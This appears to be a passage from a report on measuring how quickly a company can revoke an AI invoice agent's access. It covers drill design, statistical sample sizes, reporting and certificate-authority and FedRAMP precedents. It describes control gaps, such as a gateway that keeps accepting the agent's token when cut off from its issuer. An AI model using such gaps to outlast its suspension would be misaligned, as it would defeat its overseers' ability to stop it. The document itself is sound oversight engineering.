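8. Restore access with new credentials, and check that the old ones still fail. Some issuers may report an unexpired token as valid again once an administrator re-enables the account. Staff should also delete the test program's copies, clear any marked jobs from the queues and confirm that waiting invoices have been paid only once.

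The frequency of the marked actions limits how precisely revocation time can be measured. If one-cent payments go out every ten seconds, access could have lasted almost ten seconds beyond the last accepted payment. It is safer to report the time of the first refusal after that payment.

The measured delay also depends on when access is revoked. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) tested a prototype that checked for revocations every five seconds, and measured an average delay of 2.6 seconds and a maximum of 5.2. This is about what one would expect if revocations fell at random between checks. Timing matters much more with a 60-minute token that services check only for expiry. If staff always ran the drill just before the token expired, they would measure a delay of a few minutes, when revocation can take up to an hour. The company should run most drills at random times and add one just after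 a token is renewed to test the worst case.

These are the paths to cover.

| Path | Marked action | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Access token to the payment service | Pay one cent to the company's own account | Refused, and no payment arrives |
| Access token to the mailbox | Read a test message | Refused |
| Refresh token to the issuer | Ask for a new access token | Refused |
| API key to the supplier database | Look up a dummy supplier | Refused |
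| Sub-agent's token to the supplier database | Look up the same dummy supplier | Refused |
| Queued job | Queue a one-cent payment before the revocation, due ten minutes after it | No payment arrives |

The agent's own program should test the refresh token, rather than a separate test program with a copy of it. If the issuer replaces refresh tokens after each use, it may treat the copy as stolen and cancel everything, which would make revocation look faster than it is.

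The test program should also send requests from more than one region. In another experiment, Leon deleted a single Google key and tried it from three regions at once. In the first minute of one trial, 82% of requests from the eastern United States succeeded, compared with 60% from Europe and 32% from Asia. A company that tested only from Asia would have greatly underestimated how often the deleted key still worked elsewhere.

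A drill can miss a scheduled task that runs after the drill ends. For example, if leftover invoices go out every Friday, a drill that ends on Tuesday afternoon cannot catch them. The company can schedule a marked payment within the observation period, or leave the drill open until Saturday.

### An unreachable service and a Sunday night

The company should test revocation with broken connections as well as working ones. In one test, it should cut a service off from the issuer, revoke access and see what the service does. In all 1,000 test cases of this kind, the prototype in *Sovereign Execution Broker* refused requests after its cached answer expired. In a separate test, the company should block the route between a receiver and its gateways, as Liu and colleagues did, because the receiver will then report success even though it cannot reach them.

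Blocking these connections in the live system could also stop other agents' revocations from taking effect. It is usually better to run the test in a separate environment with the same software and settings, although the company then has to show that the settings are the same.

The out-of-hours trial tests people more than machines. Senior management agrees to it, but the staff on duty do not know when it will happen. For example, the test program might plant two identical payments at 03:00 on a Sunday.

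| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 03:00:00 | Duplicate payment goes out |
| 03:08:00 | Employee on duty decides to suspend the agent |
| 03:12:10 | Employee suspends it, after struggling to sign in from home |
| 03:13:02 | Last service starts refusing |

Revocation took 5 minutes 2 seconds, over the three-minute limit. Total exposure was 13 minutes 2 seconds, more than the ten minutes the company had decided to accept. The systems took only 52 seconds of that time, so an automated test that began with the suspension would have shown revocation well within the limit on the same night.

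### How many drills are enough

One successful drill shows that fast revocation is possible. To show that it is usual, the company needs many. The arithmetic is the same as for the sample of changes to bank details, so 59 independent drills with none late support a claim, with 95% confidence, that at least 95% of revocations finish in time:

**0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048**

A claim about 99% of revocations needs 299 drills:

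**0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.050**

Both numbers appear in *Sampling strategy and statistical analysis for radioactive waste characterization* (2019), which also gives 29 for a claim about 90%. Nuclear engineers use the method because it doesn't assume how the data are distributed, and measurements at their sites can be hard to get.

If some drills are late, the company needs more drills. The general formula in *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) gives these numbers for 95% confidence.

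| Late drills | Drills needed to claim 95% in time | Drills needed to claim 99% in time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

If one of the 59 drills is late, confidence in the 95% claim falls to about 80%. The company should choose the number of drills, and how many can be late, before it begins. If it instead responds to the late result by running another 34 drills and declares success if they are all on time, it has given itself two chances to pass, and the real confidence is lower than 95%.

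### Why 59 repeats can amount to one trial

The formula requires the measurements to be independent and come from the same distribution (Blatman, Delage and colleagues, 2017, *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination*), and this condition is easy to break.

Suppose the issuer is overloaded on one day in ten, and revocations are late on those days and on time on all others. A tester who runs 59 drills in one afternoon has a 90% chance of picking a normal day. All 59 would finish in time, and the company would claim that at least 95% of revocations are on time, when the true figure is 90%. If the tester spread the drills over 59 randomly chosen days, the chance of missing every overloaded day would be 0.2% (0.9⁵⁹).

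Liu and colleagues ran 60 rounds with the fault and got 60 identical results, because the arrangement of the machines determined the outcome. They did not treat the rounds as 60 random samples and reported no significance test. The repeats showed that the result was not a fluke of one set of machines, but a thousand more would have revealed nothing about a different fault.

The company should run its drills under the range of conditions found in ordinary use, varying the time of day, the server that responds, the age of the token and the agent's workload. It should not combine results from before and after a major change to the system. If a new payment gateway is added after drill 40, the first 40 results describe a system that no longer exists, and the company has to start counting again.

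### What to report

The report should give the median revocation time, a high percentile such as the 95th, and the maximum, using the slowest service in each drill. An average is a poor summary. If a service stops in 30 seconds in nine drills and takes an hour in the tenth, its average is about six and a half minutes, which is not close to any of the ten times.

Even the longest revocation time measured in a set of tests is not a worst case. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) simulated a set of 59 results, noted the highest, and then generated 1,000 more sets from the same source. Of these, 234 exceeded the original maximum. The number was this low because the first set happened to contain a rather high value. On average, a new set has a one in two chance of exceeding the first, since the highest result across both is equally likely to fall in either.

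The report should list failed drills separately. If a service still accepts the agent when the testers give up after 70 minutes, the drill has no revocation time, but leaving it out would make the median look better. The report should record it as "over 70 minutes" and count it as late. A drill with missing logs has an unknown result, so it cannot count towards the 59, and the company should say how many such drills there were. Zhu and Wang likewise refuse to treat missing evidence as a success after a timeout.

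The report should also list the paths that nobody tested, because a reader who sees only "59 out of 59" will assume that every path was tested.

### A conclusion for the invoice agent

Suppose the company has followed the earlier advice. The accounts payable manager and the staff on duty can suspend the agent themselves, and the supplier database now sits behind a gateway that accepts the agent's access token. The company allows one of its three minutes for a person to act on the decision and two for the systems to respond. Over nine months, it gets these results.

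| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated drills | 59, on different days, at random times while the agent was working |
| Median time from suspension until every service refused | 48 seconds |
| 95th percentile | 59 seconds |
| Maximum | 67 seconds |
| Drills over two minutes | 0 |
| Old API key | Refused in every drill |
| Marked payments in the queue | None went through |
| Unannounced drills with staff | 4, of which one took over three minutes (Sunday, 03:00) |
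| Supplier gateway cut off from the issuer | Accepted the token throughout a 20-minute test |
| Not tested | Payments already accepted by the bank |

The auditor could conclude:

The company's systems stop the invoice agent within two minutes in at least 95% of suspensions (95% confidence), provided each service can reach the issuer. If the supplier gateway loses its connection to the issuer, it does not stop the agent. Staff met the overall three-minute limit in three of four unannounced drills but missed it on a Sunday night, so the company has not shown that it can meet the limit at all hours. We did not test whether staff can cancel payments that the bank has already accepted.

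The confidence figure applies only to the first sentence. Four staff drills are far too few to support a percentage, but one failure is enough to show that the night-time procedure needs work. The company can fix the gateway by making it refuse requests when it cannot reach the issuer. The auditor should then repeat the outage test. The 59 drills would probably still be valid, because the new setting changes only what happens during an outage. The auditor should still check that nothing else changed.

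### Annual drills and continuous tests

Website certificates provide a precedent for annual drills. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC-089* (2025) requires certificate issuers to maintain a plan for revoking large numbers of certificates quickly and to test it every year. No member voted against it. Its supporters pointed to recent mass revocations in which issuers struggled to contact customers and replace certificates in time.

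Mozilla had considered a tougher test. *MRSP 3.0* (Wilson, December 2024) discussed a draft under which issuers would each year revoke 30 randomly chosen certificates within five days. Pedro Fuentes, who works for an issuer, replied that customers would lose certificates simply through bad luck, and called the idea "Harsh, but doable". *Mass Revocation Plans* instead allows tabletop exercises, simulations and controlled test environments, and excludes revoking customers' active certificates.

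That was a reasonable compromise for issuers, because their drills would disrupt other people's websites. A company testing its own invoice agent has less reason to settle for a tabletop exercise, because it bears the disruption itself and delaying some invoices by an hour does little harm. Even the tougher proposal would have provided less evidence than the number of certificates suggests. Thirty independent successes would support a claim that at least 90% of revocations succeed, but 30 certificates revoked by the same team in the same week are closer to one trial.

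FedRAMP has moved towards continuous testing for cloud providers. Under its newer authorisation route, 20x, providers demonstrate measurable security outcomes called Key Security Indicators. FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* requires automated checks of machine-based resources at least every three or seven days, apparently depending on the service's sensitivity, and checks of everything else at least every three months. Assessors must not rely on screenshots or other static output, except to judge the process that produced it. In *Key Security Indicators*, FedRAMP tells providers to collect evidence continuously and watch for settings that drift, but mostly leaves the measurements to them. Neither page prescribes a revocation drill, though the intervals for the required checks would suit one.

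The interval makes an enormous difference to what a company can claim.

| Interval between drills | Time to complete 59 | Time to complete 299 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 59 years | 299 years |
| 3 months | Nearly 15 years | About 75 years |
| 7 days | About 14 months | Nearly 6 years |
| 3 days | About 6 months | About 2.5 years |
| 1 day | About 2 months | About 10 months |

Annual drills would take 59 years to support the 95% claim, and no company will keep the same system that long. Automated tests can run often enough to support it, and when a change slows revocation, they catch it within days instead of months. But they do not test whether anyone answers the phone, and a test that runs at 02:00 every night repeats much the same conditions.

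For an agent that handles money, I expect the best arrangement is automated drills every few days at random times, plus an unannounced staff drill each quarter, at least one of them at night. An annual exercise is still worthwhile for events too disruptive to rehearse often, such as withdrawing the signing key that every agent depends on. Mozilla's *CA/Mass Revocation Events* includes customer communication and certificate replacement in its model plan, and a company's annual exercise should also cover getting the work running again.

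Automated drills can also stop working without anyone noticing. If the test program's credentials expire, every marked action will fail, and a badly designed dashboard will count those failures as successful revocations. The check that all actions succeed before each revocation would catch this. FedRAMP requires providers to treat a failure of the validation process as a vulnerability, and the company should treat a drill that did not run the same way.
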